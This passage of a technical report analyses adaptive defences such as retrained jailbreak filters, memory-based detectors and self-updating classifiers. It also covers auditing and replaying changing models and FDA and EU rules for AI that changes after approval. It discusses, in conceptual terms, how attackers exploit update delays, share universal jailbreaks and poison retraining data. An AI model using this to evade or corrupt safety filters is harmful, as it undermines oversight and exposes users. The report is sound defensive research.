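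Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the six threats. Its detector classed both kinds of misinformation prompt as ordinary, so it never reacted to them, and it scored 19 and 70 on them. On the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20 and 60 per cent of the examples. Even when the researchers gave it all the training data for those four, it scored lower than Sangfor's filter on each. This comparison comes from the makers of a competing system, but it agrees with the general point that unusual wording is an unreliable sign of unfamiliar harm.

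### Updating stored examples, and guards that stay frozen

Some systems adapt without changing any weights. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare prompts and answers with three stored collections: known jailbreaks, summaries of jailbreak strategies and typical answers to successful jailbreaks. The software searches public sources for new material at intervals the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. If the check on prompts misses a jailbreak but the check on answers catches it, the software adds the prompt to the collection of known jailbreaks.

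In one test, Chang and colleagues started the system without its usual stored material. It detected 3.3 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 80 per cent after about 90 hostile prompts. Adding an entry to a collection is faster than retraining a filter and easier to undo. However, the feedback only includes jailbreaks that the second check detects, so the system can't learn from an attack that passes both checks. The approach resembles the query histories used against image attacks, except that it stores known jailbreaks instead of everything users have sent.

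A system's name isn't enough to establish that it changes in use. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as a "co-evolving" defence with a memory of past experience. Its guard is a language model that rewrites suspicious requests as instructions for a safe answer. The guard learns from repeated encounters with attacks during training, but in use Li and colleagues freeze its weights and don't give it the examples stored during training.

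The deployed system can still revise its instructions several times if another model flags an answer as unsafe, but only within a single request. It is therefore an adaptive test-time defence. On one model, it cut the success rate of a strong automated attack from 29.4 to 8.4 per cent. The system stays fixed between requests unless the operator resumes training the guard.

### How much delay matters

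A retrained filter remains vulnerable between an attacker's first success and the next update. Suppose that finding a mistake takes 1/r tries on average, the attacker then repeats it, and a fix arrives D queries later. The attacker now has to start searching again. Each cycle lasts 1/r + D queries on average and contains 1 + D successes, so the long-run error rate is

(1 + D) / (1/r + D)

This illustration doesn't come from any of the studies above. It assumes that each fix removes only the mistake it targets and leaves r unchanged.

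| Error rate r | D = 5 | D = 50 | D = 500 | D = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

If the fix is immediate, D is zero and the error rate is r, as with Goodfellow's memorisation defence against an attacker who sends only new inputs. If D is much larger than 1/r, the attacker spends most of the time exploiting a known mistake, and the system does little better than one that never changes.

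Sangfor's figures illustrate this. An attacker who sends one query a minute sends 960 in 16 hours and 5,400 in 90 hours. With r = 0.02, cutting the delay from 90 to 16 hours lowers the error rate only from 99 to 95 per cent. With r = 0.0001, it falls from 35 to 9 per cent. Fast updates therefore help much more when mistakes are already hard to find. Goodfellow wanted models to change, while his co-authors disagreed and wanted them to make fewer mistakes, but these figures make the two aims look less like alternatives.

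Assuming that r stays the same is too pessimistic for attacks that resemble the one just fixed. Given Peng and colleagues' 15-fold reduction on modified strategies, an attacker who varied an old jailbreak would need many more tries. The assumption is more realistic for an attacker who switches to a different technique, since Sangfor's updates had only a small effect on threats they didn't target.

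The real delay is longer than the retraining time. Sangfor's 16 hours begin when staff start to confirm a problem, which may be long after the first successful attack, and a new version also has to pass a release review. A system that waits for 30 examples can't respond to the first one. If the attacker's own successes were the only examples, the error rate at r = 0.02 would be 38 per cent even if the fix arrived immediately after the thirtieth.

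Piet and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work with many different harmful requests, because people can share and reuse them. Once someone posts one on a forum, D includes the queries of everybody who copies it. An hour's delay could then lead to thousands of harmful answers, even if the person who found the jailbreak sent only a few queries. Limiting queries per account would slow one attacker's search but do less to stop many people from using a shared jailbreak.

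### Developers' use of rapid response, and the risk of poisoning

Sangfor is the best-documented example of a company that regularly retrains a jailbreak filter on failures found in use. Anthropic has described a similar policy in more general terms. In May 2025 it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against the use of its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It planned to make the model harder to jailbreak and to detect successful jailbreaks. It also expected people to discover new jailbreaks and wrote that it would need to "rapidly iterate and improve" its systems.

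The protections include classifiers that screen conversations in real time. Anthropic writes in its report on the protections that it pays people who report universal jailbreaks, employs outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks, and has "a range of rapid response options". That phrase could cover retraining a classifier, but it could also refer to other measures, such as blocking an account.

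*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use Peng and colleagues' framework and that OpenAI has proposed similar systems. One of the paper's lead researchers lists Anthropic as an affiliation, which lends some weight to the claim about Anthropic, but it is still a second-hand account of what the company does.

Huang and colleagues also found that attackers can poison this kind of update, so that the retrained filter blocks harmless requests or misses jailbreaks. Sangfor requires staff to confirm each problem before an update, partly to make poisoning harder. This check takes about two of the 16 hours, so removing it would save relatively little time. With an attacker sending one query a minute and r = 0.02, removing the check would lower the error rate from about 95.1 to 94.5 per cent.

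Human confirmation would account for a much larger share of the delay in a system such as AdaptiveGuard, which can learn from a prompt as soon as it arrives. An operator could have the software block a suspected jailbreak temporarily and train on it only after a person has checked it. The block would have to be narrow, or an attacker could use false reports to shut out honest users. The operator would also need to record which version of the filter and which temporary blocks applied to each answer.

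## Testing, reproducing and auditing a model that changes

Anyone who has a fixed model's weights can check a past answer by running the input again. If the system changes while in use, test results for one version may not hold for the next, and the operator may be unable to reproduce a past answer. An outside auditor may also see different behaviour from what customers saw.

Goodfellow's memorisation defence, a classifier that abstains on repeated inputs, shows all three problems on a small scale. If two users send it the same photograph, the first gets the label "cat" and the second gets no answer. An auditor who later sends the photograph also gets no answer, and can't tell what the first user received. Testing also changes the system. An engineer can measure its ordinary accuracy by running 10,000 different test images through it once, but on a second run it abstains on every image. If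 the engineer releases it without clearing its memory, it will also abstain when a customer sends one of those images.

### What a replay needs

To replay a past answer, an operator has to restore everything that affected it. For a deterministic fixed model, that means the input, the weights and the settings. The table lists what else each kind of system requires.

| What varies | What a replay also needs |
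|---|---|
| Computation on each input | The settings of the optimisation and the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices |
| Memory of past inputs | The stored history just before the request, the matching rule and any secret pattern in the fingerprints |
| Choice of model | The weights of the model that answered, and a record of the choice or the seed behind it |
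| Weights | The weights just before the request, or the starting weights and every later input in order, with the batches and seeds |
| Attached filter | The filter's version and threshold, its stored examples and any temporary blocks |

The order of requests matters whenever earlier inputs affect later answers. If two users' photographs reach different servers at almost the same moment, the servers' clocks may not reliably show which came first. The operator therefore has to number requests at the point where the system checks its memory.

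An operator can sometimes save the history without keeping customers' images. Blacklight compares fingerprints, so replaying one of its rejections requires the rejected image, the secret pattern and the fingerprints stored at the time. The operator would have to archive the fingerprints at each reset instead of deleting them.

A system that updates its weights needs more storage. Tent changes less than 1 per cent of a network's parameters, so for a network with 25 million parameters, a snapshot of the changed values takes up to about one megabyte. A service that processes a million images a day in batches of 64 would produce 15,625 snapshots a day, or up to about 16 gigabytes. That is affordable, but to reproduce a prediction the operator also has to keep each batch's means and standard deviations, or the other customers' images in the batch.

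### How many tests an update needs

Suppose an engineer sends a model n randomly chosen ordinary queries and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. With n = 3,000, this probability is about 5 per cent when p is 0.001 and lower when p is higher. The engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

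This conclusion applies only to the version the engineer tested. If the operator retrains a filter every week, testing all 52 versions in a year takes 156,000 queries. Each test has its own chance of passing a version that fails more than 0.1 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident about all 52 versions together, the engineer would need 6,944 successful queries for each, or about 361,000 in total.

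Sending queries to a model is easy, but somebody has to judge the answers. An engineer can avoid some of this work by comparing a new version with one that has already passed. If the new version fails on an input, either the old version also failed or the two gave different answers. The new failure rate therefore can't exceed the old one plus the rate of disagreement. If the old version passed all of 3,000 queries and the new one agrees with it on all of another 3,000 unlabelled queries, the new failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence. This method suits a filter that only allows or blocks, but it works less well for a language model, which can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

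Tent updates the model after every batch, so processing 3,000 images in batches of 64 produces about 47 versions, none of which lasts long enough to test. An engineer can freeze a copy and test it, but the live model will have changed by the time the test ends.

Even a successful test gives little assurance against the test-set attack, which needs only one mistake.

### Why public rankings exclude many of these defences

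RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every classifier it ranks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that they therefore restrict submissions, excluding classifiers that make random choices, run an optimisation loop on each input, or have gradients that are generally zero.

Some robustness benchmarks exclude randomised classifiers, partly because the same image can get different labels on different runs, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy. Random noise and optimisation loops also interfere with attacks that use gradients, so testers have to design an attack for each defence by hand.

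Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could bias the ranking. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer defences to an open one that might greatly overstate the robustness of some. That was reasonable given how misleading first evaluations of test-time defences have been. They promised to lift the restrictions if researchers developed reliable standard tests, but the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still lists all three restrictions.

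RobustBench defines a classifier as a function of one image, so a defence that depends on earlier images doesn't fit, although the benchmark's restrictions don't mention memory. An earlier contest, AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, explicitly excluded such defences by requiring every classifier to be deterministic, keep no state and process one image at a time. Any legitimate image that a model didn't classify counted as a success for the attacker. The memorisation defence would have broken the rule on state, and its abstentions would have counted as errors. Attackers could send up to 1,000 queries per image, which is the kind of traffic that stateful defences are designed to detect.

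These rules make fixed models easy to compare, but they can't show whether a dynamic defence would have done better. If a dynamic defence ranks low under them, or isn't ranked at all, that is weak evidence against it.

### Auditing a service from outside

An outside auditor usually has no access to the weights or logs and has to use the service as a customer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long the results of such an audit last. Language models from several companies read a start-up's pitch and founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. In each run, a model judged each of 216 profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 queries.

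Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its original dated name. In 2025 it had offered founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders. The difference was 0.37 in 2026 and 0.38 five weeks later.

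Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed over the year (p = 0.005). No single effect changed significantly after correction for the number of tests and the small number of founder names. The joint result is good evidence that the answers differed, but Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or substituted a different one, because the 2025 records lack the model name that the server returned.

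The broad finding was more stable than the exact figures. Models from five companies favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its newer model funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who got funding, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only that gap would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. The two DeepSeek runs were a year apart, so some of the difference may come from changes in how the company hosting the models ran them.

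Providers' documents show how a service can change while the model's name stays the same. Facchini found that Anthropic's promise of unchanging models doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. An audit of the model's refusals done before the redeployment might no longer describe what customers received. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

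Other researchers monitor services for unannounced changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for them using the probabilities that some services report for each token. The researchers requested a single token every hour from 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

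*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as reasons why a provider might alter a model without notice. One method of detecting such changes uses token probabilities. It costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, but many services don't report these probabilities. The paper presents a method that needs only the text of the answers and costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

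These methods can alert an auditor to a change, but they don't show which component changed or whether the service got worse. They are also less useful for a system designed to change, such as a filter that updates every week, because the auditor already expects the alerts. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), unannounced changes make published evaluations less reliable as evidence about the systems people use, because a company may be serving a different model from the one named in its compliance documents.

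A stateful defence could interfere with the audit. These defences treat near-identical queries as a sign of attack, and Facchini's queries differed only in the founder's details. A strict memorisation defence would have answered the first 216 queries of each run and refused the other 5,184. If the defence kept a separate history for each account, an auditor who opened a new account would start with an empty history and might get answers that a long-standing customer wouldn't.

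### Approving updates in advance

An auditor could try to decide beforehand which updates would preserve an audit's result. In earlier work, Yan and Zhang treated an update as safe if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of audit questions. Ajarra and Basu point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) that this set has to be large enough to reconstruct almost the whole model, so an owner who kept those answers unchanged could hardly change the model.

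Ajarra and Basu require only that the audited property stay the same. Their main example is statistical parity, which for a model f and two groups of people is

| P(f(x) = 1 given group 0) − P(f(x) = 1 given group 1) |

If a lender's model approves 40 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the difference in approval rates is 0.05. The owner tells the auditor which family of models the update will come from, and the auditor looks for models in that family with the same difference as the current one. In a weak audit the auditor finds one such model, while in a strong audit the auditor identifies all of them, and the owner can then switch to any of them without changing the result. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of audit are possible for any finite family, but that strong audits are impossible for families with infinite VC dimension.

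This approach gives the owner more freedom, but it protects only the property the auditor chose. An updated model could approve the same shares of men and women while rejecting many of the people the previous version approved. The owner also has to describe the possible updates in advance, which is difficult if the updates depend on what attackers send.

### Frozen models also vary

Frozen language models aren't fully reproducible either, so someone might argue that dynamic defences give up very little. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times. They set the model always to choose the most probable next token, which should remove all randomness, but they got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992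 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch for efficiency, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The tiny differences that result can change which token is the most probable. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which a user can't control, so the same prompt can produce different answers at busy and quiet times.

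Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of operations no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 55 seconds, or to 42 seconds after some improvement. Many operators would probably not accept that slowdown for every customer. They could use the slower method only for replays, but a replay would reproduce the original answer exactly only if the live service had used that method too.

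Freezing a model's weights doesn't guarantee an exact replay, because rounding differences can still change its output. But these differences don't change the weights or carry over to the next request, and an engineer can estimate how often they matter by repeating a test. A test of a frozen model therefore remains a fair guide to its average behaviour as long as its operating conditions stay similar. Retraining a filter, by contrast, is meant to change the filter's average behaviour.

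Rounding also makes a changing model harder to reproduce. If an operator reconstructs a model's weights by replaying thousands of updates, small rounding differences in early updates can affect all the later ones. Saving snapshots of the weights is therefore safer than relying on a log of inputs.

### Versions, regression tests and logs

The simplest remedy is to release updates as numbered versions instead of letting the system change continuously. Engineers can then test each version and restore an old one. Facchini proposes that every response identify the model that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. For a dynamic defence, each response would also have to identify the filter and settings. Facchini found that Claude Fable 5.1 favoured founders from elite universities more strongly after five weeks, although the server still returned the same model name. Facchini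 repeated the test only once, so the difference could have been ordinary variation. If a new filter had caused it, the model name alone would not have revealed the change.

Numbered versions also delay fixes, which gives attackers longer to use a known mistake.

Operators can require every version to pass a fixed set of tests, as Sangfor does with its jailbreak filter. This catches updates that damage something the system used to do well. The tests can miss gradual decline if engineers compare each version only with the one before. If the rule allows a drop of up to 5 points, five successive drops of 4 points would each pass, but the score would fall by 20 points in total. Comparing every version with the best earlier score prevents this.

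A fixed test also becomes less reliable the more often engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a version with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test. If engineers try ten such versions and the results are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes by luck. Keeping some test questions secret from the people who train the filter, and replacing them regularly, reduces this problem. If the system has memory, engineers also have to restore the same stored history before each test, or the questions from one test will affect the result of the next.

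Complete logs make replay possible, but they may contain private messages from many customers. The operator could also alter them after a complaint. To make such changes detectable, the operator can publish a one-way hash of each day's log. An auditor who later receives the log can compute its hash and check that it matches. A match proves that the operator hasn't changed the log since publishing the hash, but not that the log was ever complete.

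### Testing with streams of inputs

Ordinary tests treat every input separately. A dynamic defence needs tests that present a whole sequence of requests, from both honest users and attackers, and measure how the system behaves over time. Useful measures include how often an attacker can exploit the same mistake again, how many honest requests the system refuses, and how long it takes to recover after an attack.

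The order of the inputs can determine a test's result. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, clean images helped a model recover after an attack but gave little protection beforehand, so testing only one order would have been misleading.

Testing streams also takes many queries. Because each answer can affect later ones, 3,000 queries in one stream don't count as 3,000 independent trials. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of streams end in a serious failure, engineers need to test about 3,000 separate streams and find no serious failures. At 10,000 queries each, that is 30 million queries. If they tested only 59 streams and found none, they could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 5 per cent. Both results would apply only to the mixture of honest and hostile traffic in the test, and a real attacker might choose a worse one.

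### Private replay

Auditors and attackers who use the test-set attack both rely on a system repeating its answers, but the attacker needs the live service to repeat a mistake. An auditor only needs to reproduce a past answer, so the operator can restore a saved state on a private copy and let the auditor run the request there. The live service continues to change, and nobody outside can return it to its earlier state.

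Random choices need some extra care. Suppose a service picks one of four models for each request. It can calculate a seed for request number i as

sᵢ = F(K, i)

where K is a secret key and F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The seed determines which model answers. An auditor with the key can recalculate the choice for any past request, but an attacker who has seen thousands of answers can't predict the next one. The operator can change the key every day and give the auditor only expired keys. If it also publishes a hash of each key before using it, it can't invent a different key later to justify a suspicious choice.

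An auditor can also use private replay to check what a customer saw. The service could give each customer a receipt with the request number, the system's version and a digitally signed hash of the input and answer. If a customer complained, the auditor could replay the request and check the result against the receipt. In the example of the two photographs, the replay would show that the first user got a label and that the second got an abstention because the image was already in memory.

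Testing on a private copy could also make fairness audits more accurate. On a live service with memory, the first of two nearly identical applications can affect how the system treats the second. With a copy, the auditor can restore the same state before each application and change only the applicant's name.

The private copy is a security risk. Somebody who stole it could search offline for inputs that it gets wrong, and many of these would still fool the live system if that system changed slowly. Expired keys could also help an attacker, because they reveal which model gave each past answer. The operator would have to keep them from the public at least until it had retired those models.

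Secret seeds don't remove the models' mistakes either, so an attacker can still keep sending an image that fools most of the pool.

Private replay therefore removes most of the conflict over past answers, if the operator keeps good records and protects them. It can't show how a future version will behave, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests each update needs. Replay also depends on the operator granting access. A researcher who audits a service as an ordinary customer, as Facchini did, would still see only the live system. Signed receipts would, however, show which version had answered.

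## How medical-device and AI law treats models that change after approval

An operator who retrains a jailbreak filter can usually decide alone when a new version is good enough. A company that sells diagnostic software often can't, because a regulator or an independent assessor approved the software after seeing tests of one version. The United States and the European Union both let the company change the model without new approval if it described the change in advance. This rule suits planned improvements better than defences, because a company can't fully describe its response to an attack it has never seen.

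### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it may give a different answer for the same scan after a change. The AI software the FDA had approved by then was typically locked.

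A locked algorithm is a deterministic fixed model, so a fixed model whose outputs are randomised isn't locked. Goodfellow's memorisation defence isn't locked either, even though its weights never change. It may not be adaptive in the FDA's sense, because it is unclear whether storing an image counts as a learning process.

The FDA divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first learns, for example from new cases in its training database, and then updates when the new version goes into use. Engineers can test the new version between the two stages. Tent leaves no time for this testing because it changes the live model on every batch.

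The 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with their original application. One part would define a "region of potential changes" around the original device, and the other would give the steps for making those changes safely. Some changes would be too large for any plan. For instance, a company whose software helps manage scar healing could not use its plan to turn the software into a detector for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

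### What a change control plan contains

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve these plans by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency's final advice on plans for AI software is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition dates from August 2025, and FDA's summary of the 2025 edition lists the same three parts as the 2024 text:

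- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

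The guidance isn't binding, but companies must follow an approved plan. FDA warns that departing from one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seek its seizure or a court order against the company.

The protocol has to set the pass marks before anyone makes the change. The company tests each new version on data its developers haven't used for training, generally from other hospitals. It compares the results with those of the previous version and the original, to catch gradual decline. If a version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release that version. The company may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

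These tests can require a lot of data. Suppose the original model detects a condition in 90 per cent of the patients who have it, and the plan allows a new version to be at most 2 points worse. If the new version also scores 90 per cent on n such patients, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

To bring this below 2 points, the company needs scans from about 865 patients with the condition. If one scan in 50 shows the condition, the company has to collect about 43,000 scans. A company that updated its model after every attack would soon have to reuse the same test scans. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

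### What may change without a new submission

A company can make any change the plan specifies, as long as it follows the protocol. FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, four of which appear in the table.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing more than an agreed amount of sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
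| Skin-lesion software | Running on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Feeding-tube checker | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes, or accepting images from more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different method of establishing the correct answers |

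In the example, the feeding-tube checker detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but it still needs a new submission to do so. The plan includes the change to the ventilator adviser, but that change also needs a new submission because the company didn't follow the agreed method.

The rules on changing a device's purpose became stricter after 2019. The 2019 discussion paper suggested that a plan might allow software that spots early signs of a disease to become an aid to definitive diagnosis. Under section 515C, a change must stay within the device's intended use, and FDA generally expects it to stay within the conditions and patients for which the agency approved the device.

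A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. If an unplanned change couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer generally only has to document it. A manufacturer may therefore not need a plan for a security update, but it has to be able to justify that judgement.

### Automatic updates

The guidance covers software that updates itself, which FDA also calls continuous learning. The agency is willing to consider plans for such updates, whether they happen once a year or less, continuously, or at some rate in between. It warns that these updates add complexity, suggests that companies limit what the software may change, and recommends that they discuss the plan with the agency before submitting an application.

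Continuous updating is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. Each change has to be specific and testable, and a version that fails its test must not go into use. The labelling should describe the performance of the current version, and a new version may need a new device identifier. A company could meet these conditions with software that trains a new version, tests it automatically and releases it only if it passes. Meeting them would be much harder with a model like Tent. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change rather than letting the software update itself.

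The FDA may give more specific advice for some newer devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### The EU's AI Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, applies to many kinds of AI, including medical software. It treats a medical AI system as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to check it. The system must then pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

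Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43 also covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider planned them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes. This is close to the American plan, but the Act gives much less detail about testing than the FDA's guidance. Medical-device law has its own rules on changes, so a notified body may still have to approve a change that the AI Act allows.

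Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. It doesn't explicitly require providers to save every version of the weights. A provider could therefore have a log showing when the model changed but be unable to reproduce an answer the model gave before the change.

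Article 15 covers two of the main dangers of learning in use. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A filter that trains on its own labels, like the one Piet and colleagues tested, could create such a loop. The article also requires systems to be resilient against attackers, including through measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples. A provider may therefore have to respond to a new attack and also show that its response was planned or leaves the system compliant.

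These duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices.

### A medical classifier that updates after each attack

Neither set of rules deals specifically with a defence that changes in response to attacks. The following account of how they would apply to a hypothetical device is this report's interpretation, not an official one.

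Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A filter screens each image for tampering, and the manufacturer wants the defence to update whenever the filter detects an attack. The table shows which updates the manufacturer could describe when it first seeks approval.

| Update | Could the manufacturer describe it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Block copies of the altered image | Yes, with the matching rule and a limit on false alarms |
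| Make the filter stricter | Yes, within a stated range |
| Retrain the filter on more examples of a known attack | Yes, with the data, method and pass marks |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes, with the conditions for doing so |
| Retrain the filter on an unfamiliar kind of attack | Only the general procedure and the limits on harm to ordinary patients |
| Add a new type of detector | Only if the manufacturer had that detector in mind |

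Even the first update, a rule that blocks near-copies of a suspicious image, could block genuine X-rays. An intensive-care patient may have several X-rays in a few days, and they can look very similar. The plan would have to require that blocked images go to a radiologist and that the rule be tested on repeated scans of the same patient as well as scans of different people.

The fifth update is the most difficult because the manufacturer can't say in advance what the new attack will look like or provide a test set for it. The manufacturer can promise to collect examples, have radiologists label them, retrain the filter and check that it still handles ordinary scans correctly. But the FDA wants specific changes, each with its own test, so a promise to retrain against any future attack would probably be too broad. That promise would also be a weak basis for claiming under the AI Act that the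 provider had determined the change in advance.

The manufacturer might still be able to release the update without new approval. In the EU, it would have to show that the system still met the requirements and had the same purpose. In the US, it would have to show that the update couldn't significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is difficult if the filter controls which patients' scans reach the classifier.

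The manufacturer could make both arguments easier by freezing the classifier and letting the filter only refer scans to a radiologist without an automatic answer. A bad update would then cause delay and extra work, but it couldn't directly change a diagnosis. The plan could limit the share of scans the filter may refer and require a return to the previous version if the filter exceeded that limit. The manufacturer could describe this limit without knowing anything about the attack. A delay can still harm a patient with a collapsed lung, so the limit would need supporting clinical evidence.

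If the manufacturer does need new approval, the delay gives the attacker more time to reuse images that fool the system. Suppose the system misreads 2 per cent of the attacker's images and the attacker submits ten a day, resubmitting any that work. By the formula used earlier for jailbreak filters, the long-run error rate is 30 per cent if each fix arrives two days after the first success, and 95 per cent if it takes 90 days. During a long review, the hospital would do better to have radiologists read suspicious scans without the software's help.

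An attacker who knows that every detection triggers retraining could also exploit this by sending crudely altered images that resemble a rare condition, so that the filter learns to block images from patients who have it. Both regimes treat data poisoning as foreseeable. FDA asks how a company will stop people from adding malicious data to influence the model, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures against it where appropriate. The manufacturer should therefore describe in advance how it will confirm that an attack is real before training on it.

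After a fix, the manufacturer also has to consider patients whose scans the old version has already analysed. FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun those scans on the new version, and whether it will tell patients and users about clinically significant differences. Rerunning the scans on the new version would show whether a doctor should look at them again, which replaying the old version would not.

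The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes and how the company will test them. This helps hospitals understand the device, but it could also help an attacker predict the defence. The agency lets companies leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a manufacturer could probably publish the limits on its filter while keeping the exact matching rule and threshold private.
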